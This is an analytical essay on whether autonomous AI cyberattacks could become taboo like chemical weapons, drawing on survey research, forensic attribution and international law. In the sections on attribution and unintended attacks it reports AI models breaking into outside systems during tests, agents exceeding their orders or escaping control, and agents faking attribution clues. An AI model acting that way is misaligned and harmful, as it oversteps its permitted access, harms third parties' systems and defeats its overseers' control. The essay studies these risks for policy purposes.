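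Germany's use of gas in 1915 is evidence against Legro's explanation. By his own account, the German army was skeptical of gas then too, but tried it because advocates said it would break the stalemate. Desperation could have overcome the army's dislike of gas again. That dislike was also more professional than moral. Legro wrote in a 2000 chapter that the German army had "no qualms" about adding gas to its arsenal.

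Price and Legro may be describing parts of the same process, since officers had less reason to build careers and doctrines around a weapon that politicians might never let them use. Mazanec's theory of self-interest needs some adjustment here, because in wartime Britain the armed services did much to decide what the country's interests were.

Legro's account is discouraging for a norm against autonomous cyberattacks. Cyber commands exist to break into networks, and they resemble the bomber force of 1940 more than the neglected gas units. If an autonomous agent accidentally shut down a foreign hospital, officers who believed in constant hacking might well treat the enemy's angry response as a reason to hack more.

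### Who can break the rule

The ban on gas was also harder for individual soldiers to break than other wartime limits. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds that states generally followed the chemical weapons treaties in the twentieth century, that limits on attacking civilians generally failed, and that rules on prisoners worked in some wars and not in others. In his book *Order within Anarchy*, he partly attributes these differences to how much room individuals have to violate each rule. A soldier can shoot a prisoner on his own, whereas a gas attack requires special munitions, trained units and usually orders from above.

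In Morrow's record, states respected the ban on a method (gas) but not the limits on targets (bombing civilians), which should worry people who hold the middle view. The comparison is a little unfair, because air forces badly wanted to bomb cities and "civilian target" is vaguer than "gas". But limits on cyber targets would be vague too, because a power station that also supplies an air base is at least as ambiguous as the factories and railways that bombers aimed at.

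Neither kind of rule works well for attack agents, because a contractor or a criminal can run an agent without a general's permission, and the agent may take a step that nobody ordered.

### Why "norms or interests" is too crude

*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) distinguishes five mechanisms in the nuclear case. People often attribute restraint in using gas and nuclear weapons to either conscience or self-interest, but the paper argues that each of these categories combines different causes, which can have opposite effects.

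Two of the mechanisms that restrain states rely on self-interest. Leaders hold back because retaliation would do unacceptable damage (the cost mechanism) and because they believe the enemy would carry it out (the credibility mechanism). When President Eisenhower threatened massive nuclear retaliation in the 1950s, critics accepted that it would be devastating but doubted that he would carry out the threat, since doing so could have led to the destruction of the United States.

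Two more mechanisms are moral. In the taboo mechanism, people consider the weapon wrong in itself, whatever it hits. In the noncombatant immunity mechanism, they object to it because it kills civilians or does harm out of proportion to the military gain. The last mechanism is contestation, in which people argue about which norms apply and what they mean, and the side that wins support decides what counts as acceptable. Many studies leave it out because they treat a norm as a fixed rule that is either strong or weak.

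New technology can help distinguish between the five explanations. An American nuclear strike on China's missile silos might kill three to four million people with standard warheads. Small, accurate warheads might reduce the toll to as few as 700, according to an estimate that Goddard and Larkin cite, though they warn that no nuclear weapon is inherently precise. Accurate weapons make nuclear use more likely if leaders have held back because of the cost or the civilian deaths, but not if they have held back because any use is taboo. Smaller weapons may also strengthen deterrence by making a threat to retaliate more believable.

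The same distinctions apply to gas. The Washington experts who would have banned its use only against cities were thinking about noncombatant immunity, while Hughes's absolute ban drew the line that a taboo needs. Hughes won by contestation. In 1942, Stalin feared a German gas attack, and Churchill promised to answer one with British gas. Germany could easily imagine the cost of retaliation, but the threat was less credible. Britain's chiefs of staff were alarmed by Churchill's promise, partly because they could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas.

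The accuracy of attack agents is the most likely source of trouble for a norm against them. Suppose an agent disables one radar station, harms no civilians and deletes itself. Someone who objects to cyberattacks only because they hurt civilians would have no complaint, and the agent's owner could present it as the humane alternative to a missile. Goddard and Larkin describe a similar argument over drones, whose accuracy helped supporters of "targeted killing" weaken the norm against assassination. Campaigners for a taboo would have to explain what is wrong with an autonomous cyberattack that goes exactly as planned. Opponents of gas faced the same question about its use against soldiers in trenches, but they could point to an existing law.

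### Which conditions carry over

The explanations fit together best in sequence. Diplomats treated gas as a separate category of weapon before gas weapons existed, and restored that category after the First World War. The resulting stigma and the drawbacks of gas as a weapon kept armies from building their plans around it. Fear of retaliation then helped the limit survive the Second World War, the conflict most likely to destroy it, and later governments treated that survival as proof that using gas was unacceptable.

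The norm against chemical weapons did not need every condition to hold at all times. The early ban on gas failed in 1915, but gas still became taboo, so a late start would make a norm against autonomous cyberattacks harder to establish, but not impossible. A lack of military enthusiasm matters more, because limits on submarines and bombing failed where armed services wanted the weapon.

| Condition behind the gas taboo | For autonomous cyberattacks | Reason |
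|---|---|---|
| States banned it before anyone had it | Absent | Attackers are already using AI agents |
| Diplomats had an older rule to restate | Uncertain | The UN norm on critical infrastructure limits targets, not autonomy |
| Victims could tell it from other weapons | Absent | A blackout looks the same whether an agent or a person caused it |
| The public feared it as a threat to civilians | Uncertain | People fear attacks on hospitals and power grids, but not necessarily autonomous ones |
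| Its own promoters advertised the danger | Present | AI companies publicize how well their models can hack |
| Leading armed services had little enthusiasm for it | Absent | Cyber commands exist to hack, and the US Army wants agents |
| Enemies could retaliate in kind | Uncertain | Major powers could, but only against an attacker they can identify |
| Other weapons could do most of the same work | Uncertain | Skilled human hackers can, but they are scarce |
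| Senior commanders controlled its use | Absent | Criminals can run agents, and an agent can exceed its orders |
| Rivals fought a major war without using it | Absent | No war between major cyber powers has tested their restraint |
| Using it marked a state as uncivilized | Uncertain | Governments deny hacking, but perhaps more from secrecy than shame |
| Inspectors could later count and destroy the stocks | Absent | Anyone can copy software, and nobody can count the copies |

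## Whether autonomous cyberattacks can be stigmatized

People stigmatize methods of attack as well as the harm they do. For example, most people would object to gassing soldiers whom an army could lawfully shoot. To test whether cyberattacks carry such a stigma, researchers have to hold the harm constant and change only the weapon. Several teams have done this in surveys, mostly of Americans. None found a stigma against cyberattacks, and in some surveys people objected to them less than to other kinds of force.

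### Six ways to destroy a factory

*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a January 2023 survey of 1,046 American adults that compared six weapons. In the survey's scenario, Japan is fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the US military is considering a strike on a factory that makes weapons for enemy warships. Respondents read a short description of each type of weapon and then saw ten pairs of possible strikes. They rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and chose one from each pair.

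Four features of each strike varied at random: the country, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent), and whether the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Because the features vary independently in this design, called a conjoint experiment, researchers can separate the effect of the weapon from the effect of the number of deaths.

With everything else equal, approval was 0.91 points lower for a nuclear strike than for a conventional one, 0.76 lower for biological weapons, 0.73 lower for chemical weapons and 0.24 lower for cluster munitions. Approval fell by 0.33 points when deaths rose from "some" to "many", and by 0.57 when they rose to "a massive amount". The better chance of success raised approval by only 0.18 points.

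Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties influenced people most, and 71 percent of respondents said the number of casualties was very important to them. In these figures, though, making a strike chemical reduced approval more than raising the deaths from the lowest level to the highest did.

Cyber operations received the highest average approval, but their lead over conventional weapons was only 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. Allison and colleagues report a clearer preference for cyber when people had to choose between two strikes. The table gives the average approval predicted by their statistical model for a strike on a Russian factory with a 65 percent chance of success.

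| Weapon | Kills "some" | Kills "many" | Kills "a massive amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Conventional | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Cluster | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Chemical | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Biological | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Nuclear | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Cyberattacks lead in approval when the strike kills "some" people, but the lead practically disappears at higher death tolls. The sample is too small to be sure of that drop. Even so, a cyberattack that kills "a massive amount" of people gets slightly more approval than a chemical attack that kills only "some". A stigma shows up in survey data as an approval gap like the one between chemical and conventional weapons, and cyberattacks have no such gap.

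Fear of retaliation doesn't explain the ranking. About 87 percent of respondents expected a significant Chinese counterattack after a conventional strike, and about 88 percent expected one after a chemical strike.

### What the ranking leaves open

The respondents were judging their own country's attack on a military target, and were not asked to imagine being the victims or to consider an attack on a hospital. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity but were not a random sample. The questions referred to "cyber" weapons without specifying whether a person or an AI system was running the attack, so the answers can't show what people think of autonomous attacks.

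It also doesn't measure what leaders think, though leaders do pay some attention to the public. Allison and colleagues cite an experiment in which British members of parliament changed their views after seeing poll results, and work by Smetana, Sukin and colleagues showing that public preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support nuclear use. But voters can't punish a government for an attack they never hear about, and governments keep most cyber operations secret.

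Allison and colleagues think their results make the future of cyber arms control look "particularly bleak", but attitudes at one moment are weak evidence for so strong a conclusion. Americans in 2023 had grown up with a ban on chemical weapons. In 1926, before the stigma that Price describes had fully taken hold, the American Legion was calling gas humane. A survey of veterans that year might have found that they viewed gas much as they viewed artillery.

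In a later article for a general audience, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, the same three researchers suggest that cyber operations could become as contested as cluster munitions if AI-enabled attacks caused large infrastructure failures or long civilian disruption. That would still be far from a taboo, since fewer than a third of their respondents strongly supported a ban on cluster munitions, compared with more than two thirds for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

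### When Americans are the victims

In other experiments, respondents read about an attack on their own country and say how it should respond. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had almost 1,100 Americans read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. They varied the amount of damage and whether the attackers used software, aircraft or nuclear weapons. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent were willing to retaliate with airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, compared with 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear, they reported in Good Authority.

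Researchers call this reluctance to answer a cyberattack with physical force a "firebreak", after the cleared strip that stops a forest fire from spreading. They disagree about its cause. According to *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023), the reason is unclear because people respond psychologically to cyber and conventional terrorism in similar ways.

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) found in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* that the firebreak disappears when a cyberattack kills people. In October 2018 they showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel realistic television news reports of a terrorist attack on a railway. In some reports, a train derailed and seven passengers died. In others, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each outcome had a cyber version and a conventional one.

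Support for military retaliation was as high after the lethal cyberattack as after the lethal conventional attack. It was lowest after the cyber theft, by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Anger explained much of the link between watching an attack and wanting to retaliate, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not.

Seven deaths closed the gap in one experiment, but thousands of deaths left it open in the other. A news video may make people angrier than a written description, and "terrorists" may be easier to hate than an unnamed attacker. Nationality could also matter, since British and Israeli respondents produced most of the pattern that Shandler and colleagues found, while Americans' support for retaliation hardly varied between the versions. It is therefore unclear whether deaths would remove the firebreak among Americans.

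Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave examined the kind of damage in more detail in a conjoint experiment, described in The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022). American respondents chose harsher retaliation as deaths rose, and they treated billions of dollars in losses about as seriously as several deaths. Whether the victim was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less. This is a problem for people who favor limits on targets, because they count on special outrage over hospitals. Król's casualty threshold better matches how these respondents judged attacks.

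### Cadets and wargames

Future officers are somewhat closer to the people who would make these decisions. For *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia with four American and eight Somali casualties. Depending on the version, it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and the attackers were Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor.

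A third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force, so the firebreak did not hold for everyone. By Sukin and Hedgecock's measure, 41 percent escalated after a cyberattack and only 5 percent after an armed one. Part of that difference comes from the measure, which counts moving from software to physical force as escalation and leaves a cadet responding to an armed attack fewer ways to escalate. Sukin and Hedgecock do show that the cadets' choices were far from random. The cadets were also less likely to choose the most severe option, a physical attack on a state, after a cyberattack than after an armed one.

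Sukin and Hedgecock add that the cadets may have seen more deniable operations, including cyberattacks, as more legitimate ethically and legally. If so, their view of cyberattacks was nearly the opposite of stigma.

Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders an "offramp" in a crisis, a way to respond without military force. This reputation is an obstacle for campaigners, because many officials see a cyberattack as a way to avoid some of the horrors of war. Opponents of gas could present it as adding to those horrors.

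Support for retaliation does not by itself show that people think a weapon is disgraceful, since people also want to strike back after an ordinary bombing, and bombs are not taboo. A better test of stigma is to compare responses to attacks that do equal harm with different weapons. Among Kreps and Schneider's respondents, support for airstrikes was seven points higher after a nuclear attack than after a conventional one, and thirteen points lower after a cyberattack.

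### Would the public uphold a taboo in wartime?

Public disapproval in peacetime may not last once a war starts. Sagan and Valentino tested this for nuclear weapons in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In 2015 they asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started and that had already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could invade, which would likely kill 20,000 more Americans, or try to shock Iran into surrender by attacking a city from the air. The scenario had three versions of the air attack: a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, and a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

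*How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) summarizes the results. Americans preferred a nuclear or conventional strike that killed 100,000 civilians to the invasion, but they preferred the invasion to a strike that killed 2 million. Yet about 60 percent said they would approve if the president chose the strike that killed 2 million. Sagan told Stanford University (2017) that the public's support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

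Another version offered a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power. About 41 percent took the deal, and about 40 percent still preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. Preble takes the continued support for the strike as a sign of vengefulness, since those respondents could have ended the war without either the strike or the invasion.

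Later studies found more resistance to nuclear use. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) summarizes an experiment by Koch and Wells in which vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack and an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation each reduced support for such an attack. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) repeated the choice between a ground war and a strike that would kill 2 million people. Between 15 and 36 percent preferred the strike, depending on the version. When Allison and colleagues offered respondents a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65 percent chance, 76 percent chose the non-nuclear strike.

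These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Sagan and Valentino's scenario, the alternative to a nuclear strike was the deaths of 20,000 American soldiers, and the enemy had no nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues offered several other weapons, and the enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons. People also seem more willing to endorse a limit in general than to keep to it in a particular war. In a survey reported by UMass Amherst, 62 percent supported allowing nuclear use only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans, a rule that would have forbidden any nuclear strike in Sagan and Valentino's scenario.

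The public's commitment to the taboo against chemical weapons may be shallow too. Allison and colleagues cite Blair, Chu and Schwartz, who judged that many people who profess the taboo are insincere.

Nuclear weapons have gone unused in war since 1945 despite such attitudes, so public opinion can't be the only thing holding governments back. Restraint must also come from leaders' beliefs, deterrence, or both. A norm against autonomous cyberattacks might therefore take hold among governments before the public cared about it. But voters would do little to protect the norm if a president decided that using an AI agent could save 20,000 soldiers.

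### Does it matter that a machine did it?

No published survey appears to compare an autonomous cyberattack with the same attack by human hackers. The closest evidence concerns physical weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what participants read about targeting risks, such as a weapon misidentifying its target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

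People in all four countries reacted similarly to the risk information, and the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China. If Chinese respondents feel the same about autonomous cyberattacks, campaigners would find it hardest to persuade people in one of the countries whose support they most need. But the results may not carry over to software, because a drone that chooses whom to kill is much easier to fear than a program that steals passwords on its own.

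Autonomy could make people object more to a cyberattack, because nobody chose each step. It could also make the attack easier to accept, because precise weapons, such as autonomous ones, may let their users feel less responsible for the result, as Allison and colleagues suggest, citing the philosopher Shannon Vallor. It is unclear whether blaming the software would work as an excuse. Allison and colleagues also cite evidence that Americans tend to assume heavy civilian damage was intentional.

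A fairly simple experiment could settle some of this. Respondents would read about a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, with half told that hackers directed every step and half that an AI agent did. In a further version, the agent would exceed its orders. If people condemned the agent's attack more even when it followed orders, a rule against autonomous attacks themselves would have some basis in public feeling. If they condemned the agent's attack more only when it exceeded its orders, they would be objecting to the loss of control, which would better support a rule requiring human control.

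### Harm without visible bodies

Some skeptics think cyberattacks can never disgust people the way gas does, because the victims are out of sight. Kreps and Schneider suggest this as one reason for their results. A cyberattack has no bombs or bullets to cause "visceral fear", and people killed by a power cut may die days later.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, makes a similar argument about governments. She divides technologies into kinetic ones, such as aircraft and chemical weapons, and non-kinetic ones, such as the internet and automation. States have made binding agreements on several kinetic technologies but, in her account, at best informal arrangements on non-kinetic ones. She argues that leaders feel less urgency about harms they can't see or touch.

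The pattern is looser than she suggests. Governments have long regulated the radio spectrum, which she counts as non-kinetic, through binding rules at the International Telecommunication Union. The only control she lists for autonomous weapons, which she counts as kinetic, is a political declaration.

Attitudes toward biological weapons are a better reason to doubt the skeptics. Very few Americans have seen a victim of germ warfare, even in a photograph, but respondents in the factory survey disliked biological weapons about as much as chemical ones. Allison and colleagues note that memories of the coronavirus pandemic may have contributed. Still, people know what disease does to a body, so they can picture the injury without having seen the weapon used.

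The harm from cyberattacks is harder to picture. A patient who dies because a cyberattack forced an ambulance to drive to a more distant hospital looks like any other patient who arrived too late. The experiment by Koch and Wells suggests that campaigners could address this by describing the consequences in detail, such as ventilators on battery power, canceled operations, and nurses trying to work out blood types without records. That would probably make people angry. In the railway experiment, even a cyber theft in which nobody died made viewers angrier than people who saw no report.

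Anger is directed at whoever did the harm, though, and a taboo needs people to recoil from the weapon itself.

### What a lethal attack would change

Optimists may expect opinion to turn against cyberattacks once one on a hospital or water system kills enough people, and the experiments partly support this. Deaths raised support for retaliation in the studies by Shandler and by Leal and Musgrave, and cyberattacks lost their lead in the factory survey when a strike killed "many".

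Past incidents have not led to a popular movement against cyberattacks. In 2015 a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut off more than 230,000 people in freezing weather. A patient in Germany died in 2020 after an attack on one hospital forced her transfer to another, and a London hospital trust later linked a patient's death to ransomware. These incidents killed few people, and only indirectly, so a cyberattack that poisoned a water supply and had hundreds of victims might have a much greater effect.

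The factory survey gives some idea of how far opinion might move. Respondents gave the same approval to a cyberattack that killed "a massive amount" of people as to a conventional attack that did so, and clearly less to a chemical one. Mass deaths led them to judge the cyberattack like an attack with conventional weapons, which armies use routinely.

To stigmatize autonomy in particular, campaigners would probably need a disaster that human hackers would not have caused, such as an AI agent shutting down a city's water supply after its operators had told it only to spy. Even then, the victim might first retaliate in kind, as Britain did with gas after the German chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915.

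## Whether violations can be detected and blamed on a state

When chlorine drifted over the French lines at Ypres, it was clear who had released it because it came from the German trenches. If a city's water supply failed today, by contrast, its engineers would first have to work out whether the cause was an attack or a fault. Investigators would then have to find out who had broken in and whether a government had ordered it. To prove a breach of a rule against autonomous attacks, they would also have to show that the attack was autonomous.

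Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the next. Malware on the pumps proves that somebody attacked the city, but doesn't identify the attacker. An intercepted order from a foreign general might identify both the attacker and the government behind it without revealing whether people or software carried out the attack.

### How investigators trace a chemical attack

With gas, laboratories can usually identify the chemical present. Under the OPCW's procedures, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected country as a reference, use two on site, and set five aside. If the case needs more work, at least two independent laboratories elsewhere run their own tests. Officials also keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the sample, so that nobody can plausibly claim it was switched.

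Impurities in a chemical weapon can help show where it came from. The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026) explains that no chemical is completely pure, and that leftover ingredients and by-products vary with the recipe and storage. After sarin attacks in Syria in 2017, one laboratory made sarin from several batches of a key ingredient, including material from the Syrian government's stockpile, and the by-products closely resembled those in samples from the attack sites. By contrast, mustard gas from a 2015 attack was black and tarry, with impurities typical of an improvised process, so investigators thought it extremely unlikely to have come from a government's stocks.

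A match means little, though, unless investigators know how often unrelated samples would match equally well. Forensic scientists express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio. In one of the OPCW's worked examples, a certain degree of similarity is about 38 times as likely if two samples share an origin as if they don't. Calculating this ratio requires a large collection of reference samples, and chemical attacks are too rare to provide one. Experts can often say only that two samples are consistent with a common source.

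Chemical analysis alone can't show who ordered an attack. In 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention created an Investigation and Identification Team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks, but only in Syria. Its fifth report (OPCW, 2026) concerns a chlorine attack in October 2016. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. It also studied satellite images and the remains of the gas cylinder, and considered whether someone could have staged the scene.

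The team cannot convict anyone or force anyone to hand over evidence. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's. That gives some support to Król's view that governments can condemn a culprit on fair but imperfect evidence. The EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service, treated the finding as established about a week after the report came out.

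But the finding came more than nine years after the attack. A government in power can refuse investigators access, and the team first gained access to Syria from the new government, after the old one had fallen.

Outside Syria, the OPCW usually does not name a culprit. The OPCW (2025) reported that independent laboratories had found CS, a tear gas that armies may not use as a weapon, in grenades, soil and plants from the Ukrainian front line, and that the chain of custody was intact. But it did not say which side had used the gas, according to AFP's *Chemical weapons watchdog says found banned CS agent in Ukraine-supplied samples* (2025).

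Ukraine then investigated a 2024 attack itself and blamed Russian troops. The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The EU and 35 countries welcomed the report, but Russia's envoy dismissed it, claiming that it depended on a fake post from a defunct Telegram channel. For cyberattacks, governments might find it easier to copy this arrangement, in which the victim makes the accusation and an international body vouches for its handling of the evidence, than to copy a full investigation team.

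### How governments trace a cyberattack

A victim may not know that a cyberattack has happened. A blackout is obvious, but ordinary equipment failure can also cause one, and a careful spy may leave everything working. Once a victim knows that someone broke in, analysts compare the intrusion with earlier ones. They look at the code, the servers the intruders used, the hours they worked, and what they seemed to be after. A group that reuses a server or works Moscow office hours for months gradually gives analysts more evidence of who it is.

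Attackers sometimes plant false clues about who they are. During the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware knocked out the organizers' computers. Parts of the code pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers found that the attackers had forged a clue, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Unlike chemical investigators, who have too few samples to compare, cyber investigators have plenty, but attackers can copy each other's tools.

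The best evidence often comes from spying on the attackers. Dutch intelligence reportedly broke into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera in their building. Such evidence can show both who carried out an attack and whom they work for. But a government that publishes it loses the source, so public accusations tend to give conclusions and only some of the evidence. Allies that have seen the rest may join the accusation, but other countries have to decide whether they trust the accuser.

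No international body that investigates state cyberattacks has standing comparable to that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). One reason is that the OPCW enforces a treaty that defines what is forbidden and requires members to accept inspections, while UN members have agreed only on voluntary norms for state hacking. Another is that a victim would have to let foreign investigators examine its networks, and some of them might work for governments that want to break into those networks.

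Evidence of a cyberattack is also harder to share than a soil sample, which can be split so that the accused state can test half. Analysts can use a cryptographic fingerprint to show that nobody has changed a computer file since they collected it, but not that the file came from the victim's network. The countries that are best at attribution are also among the best at hacking, since they do much of their attribution by hacking. They would gain little by helping to build up a neutral investigator that might one day accuse them.

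A body that only checked how a victim had collected and stored its evidence, as the OPCW did for Ukraine, would avoid some of these problems because it would not need to see the secret intelligence. But that intelligence is often what links the hackers to a government, so without it the body could vouch only for the part of the case that is easiest to prove.

### What AI hides and what it reveals

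An agent has fewer habits for analysts to recognize. It can work around the clock, which removes working hours as a clue to its origin, and it can write new tools for each target. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) summarizes a workshop where legal and technical experts expected AI to make operations harder for victims to detect, partly because malicious code could rewrite itself to get past defenses.

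An agent could also imitate someone else's habits. Security companies publish detailed reports on how particular groups work, and an attacker could give those reports to an agent to imitate. Forging a convincing trail without an agent took skill and patience. Even an agent with no such instructions could mislead investigators, because many attackers may use the same model, and unrelated intrusions might then contain similar code.

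Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, accept that existing attribution methods can still work but expect machine-generated false signals to make them less reliable. They also note that a few people can direct thousands of agents, and that an agent is hard to distinguish from a human user from the outside. They are more hopeful than the workshop about detecting attacks, writing that agentic AI "compresses detection timelines from months to seconds". The paper and the workshop could both be right about different attacks, since defensive software may catch a noisy agent quickly but miss a quiet one.

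AI companies may also hold evidence of an attack. If an attacker rents access to a model that runs on a company's servers, the company can see the instructions, the model's replies and the account behind them. Anthropic used this access to estimate how much of the 2025 Chinese spying campaign its Claude model had carried out. Google and OpenAI have also reported misuse of their models by groups linked to states.

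Such records are the best available evidence of autonomy because they show what a person typed and what the model then did unprompted. Investigators who can see only the victim's network have to infer autonomy. An intrusion that hits forty systems in a minute was probably automated, but a human team with good scripts might do the same, and an attacker who wanted to hide an agent could make it work more slowly.

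Investigators may also find useful traces in the attack software. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a tool that Russian state hackers used against Ukrainian targets, which queried an openly available language model. Investigators can tell from such queries that AI was involved, but not how much it decided. They would learn more from an attack agent that carried its own instructions, if defenders captured it before it deleted itself.

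However, attackers can easily avoid leaving records with an AI company by running an open-weight model on their own machines, and a military that builds its own agents doesn't need an outside supplier. Company records will therefore tend to be more useful for identifying criminals and hurried state hackers than the well-funded cyber commands that a norm most needs to restrain. Even when a company has the records, Beijing is unlikely to accept evidence from an American firm that also sells to the Pentagon.

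### Attacks that nobody intended

Until recently, a victim could assume that someone had meant to break into its systems, even if the damage went further than the intruder planned. That assumption weakened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests and agents in other tests also got into outside systems. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, OpenAI had tried to contain its models and never meant them to attack anyone. The models were single-mindedly pursuing a narrow test task.

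In that case the public learned what had happened. A military laboratory whose agent escaped might prefer to say nothing. The victim would then see an unexplained intrusion from a rival's network and might well retaliate. Just Security warns that the danger would be greater with agents deliberately sent against real targets, because losing control of them could lead to direct military confrontation.

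Accidents also give a government caught by investigators a new excuse: it could admit that the agent was its own but claim that it had escaped from a test. This is harder to disprove than a flat denial, since the government concedes most of the evidence, but it may do less harm to a norm. A government that calls its attack an accident accepts that a deliberate one would have been wrong, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat such excuses as a sign that a norm exists.

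Other states could judge the excuse by what the government did next. If its agent really had escaped, the government would have good reason to warn the victim quickly, shut the agent down, and help with the cleanup. The German commander at Anzio believed the Allies' explanation of the escaping gas. A government that kept quiet for three weeks while its agent copied files would be much harder to believe.

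### When a state is responsible for its agents

The law on when to hold a state responsible for a cyberattack is clearer than the evidence of who was behind it. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted articles setting out when a state is responsible for other people's acts. Samuli Haataja, an Australian legal scholar, applies them to autonomous tools in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga 2021). He concludes that autonomy changes almost nothing, because responsibility still depends on the link between the state and the people who built or launched the agent.

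| Who launches the agent | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|
| A military or intelligence unit | Yes, even if the unit disobeys orders, unless its members act purely for themselves |
| A company that the state has legally empowered to hack for it | Yes, when the company acts in that role |
| A private group acting on the state's instructions or under its "effective control" | Yes, for that operation and for acts incidental to it |
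| A group that got only general support from the state, such as money or malware | No, not on that basis alone |
| A group whose attack the state later adopts as its own | Yes, but expressing approval is not enough |

Suppose a state hires a company to sabotage an enrichment plant with an autonomous software agent, and the agent also damages a plant in a third country. Haataja thinks the state would probably be responsible for the damage to both plants, because the company launched the agent to carry out the state's mission. The answer would be different if the company had added ransomware to make money for itself. Legal responsibility depends on whether the people were acting for the state, not on whether the software followed its orders.

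He reasons that software only pursues goals that people have given it. The Hugging Face incident fits this fairly well, since the models were still working on their assigned task. An agent that developed its own aims would weaken the argument, but the conclusion might not change, because a state organ would still have chosen to release it.

The larger gap concerns proxies. The "effective control" test is demanding. It comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for rebels. The International Court of Justice held that providing training, money and intelligence did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' acts, and that it had to control the particular operation. According to a widely used expert manual that Haataja cites, a state that merely supplies malware to a group does not control what the group does with it. A group given ordinary malware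 still needs skilled hackers. A capable attack agent would supply much of that skill, so the state would be giving far more help with no more legal responsibility. The state might be breaching other duties, such as the duty to stop harmful activity from its own territory, but an accuser could not treat the attack as the state's own.

American policy may widen this gap. A presidential memorandum of August 2026 created a program in which private companies, under federal control, hack foreign criminal groups. Just Security reports that officials are to assume a group has no link to a foreign government unless intelligence clearly shows one. This presumption makes operations easier to approve, but Russia could cite it the next time the United States blamed the Russian government for a criminal gang's actions. The United States would probably be responsible for its own contractors' attacks, since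 the contractors would be hacking on its authority.

The experts at the Lieber Institute workshop largely agreed that existing law covers AI-enabled operations, although some thought the scale and speed of such operations might force lawyers to reconsider. Csernatoni and Pawlak likewise hold that states remain responsible for the operations they deploy, but expect the facts to become much harder to prove.

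Haataja (2024) argues in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that whether an attack is legal depends mainly on its effects. The law therefore works more like a rule about which targets may be attacked than a rule about which means may be used. A victim that goes to court over a blackout need not prove that an autonomous agent caused it.

Haataja is more worried about automatic "hack-backs", in which defensive software counterattacks on its own. To act lawfully, the software would have to assess the facts and the law correctly within moments, including who was behind the attack, which can take human investigators months to work out. If an attacker routed an intrusion through a hospital in a neutral country, the software might strike the hospital.

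### Why compliance is hard to check

An inspector would learn much less from an AI model on a government's servers than from a chemical factory's stocks, because the same model can defend a network or attack one. Project Glasswing used Anthropic's Mythos Preview for defense, but according to Just Security, there were reports in June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in offensive operations. The two uses differ in the instructions and tools around the model, which an operator can delete before an inspection.

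A government that wanted to prove its innocence would also face the problem Król raised, that a software flaw is useful only while it stays secret. If the government showed inspectors the flaws it knew about, it could no longer use them for spying, which the norm might allow. It also could not prove that it had disclosed them all. Victims face a milder version of this problem, since explaining how they caught an intruder helps the next one hide.

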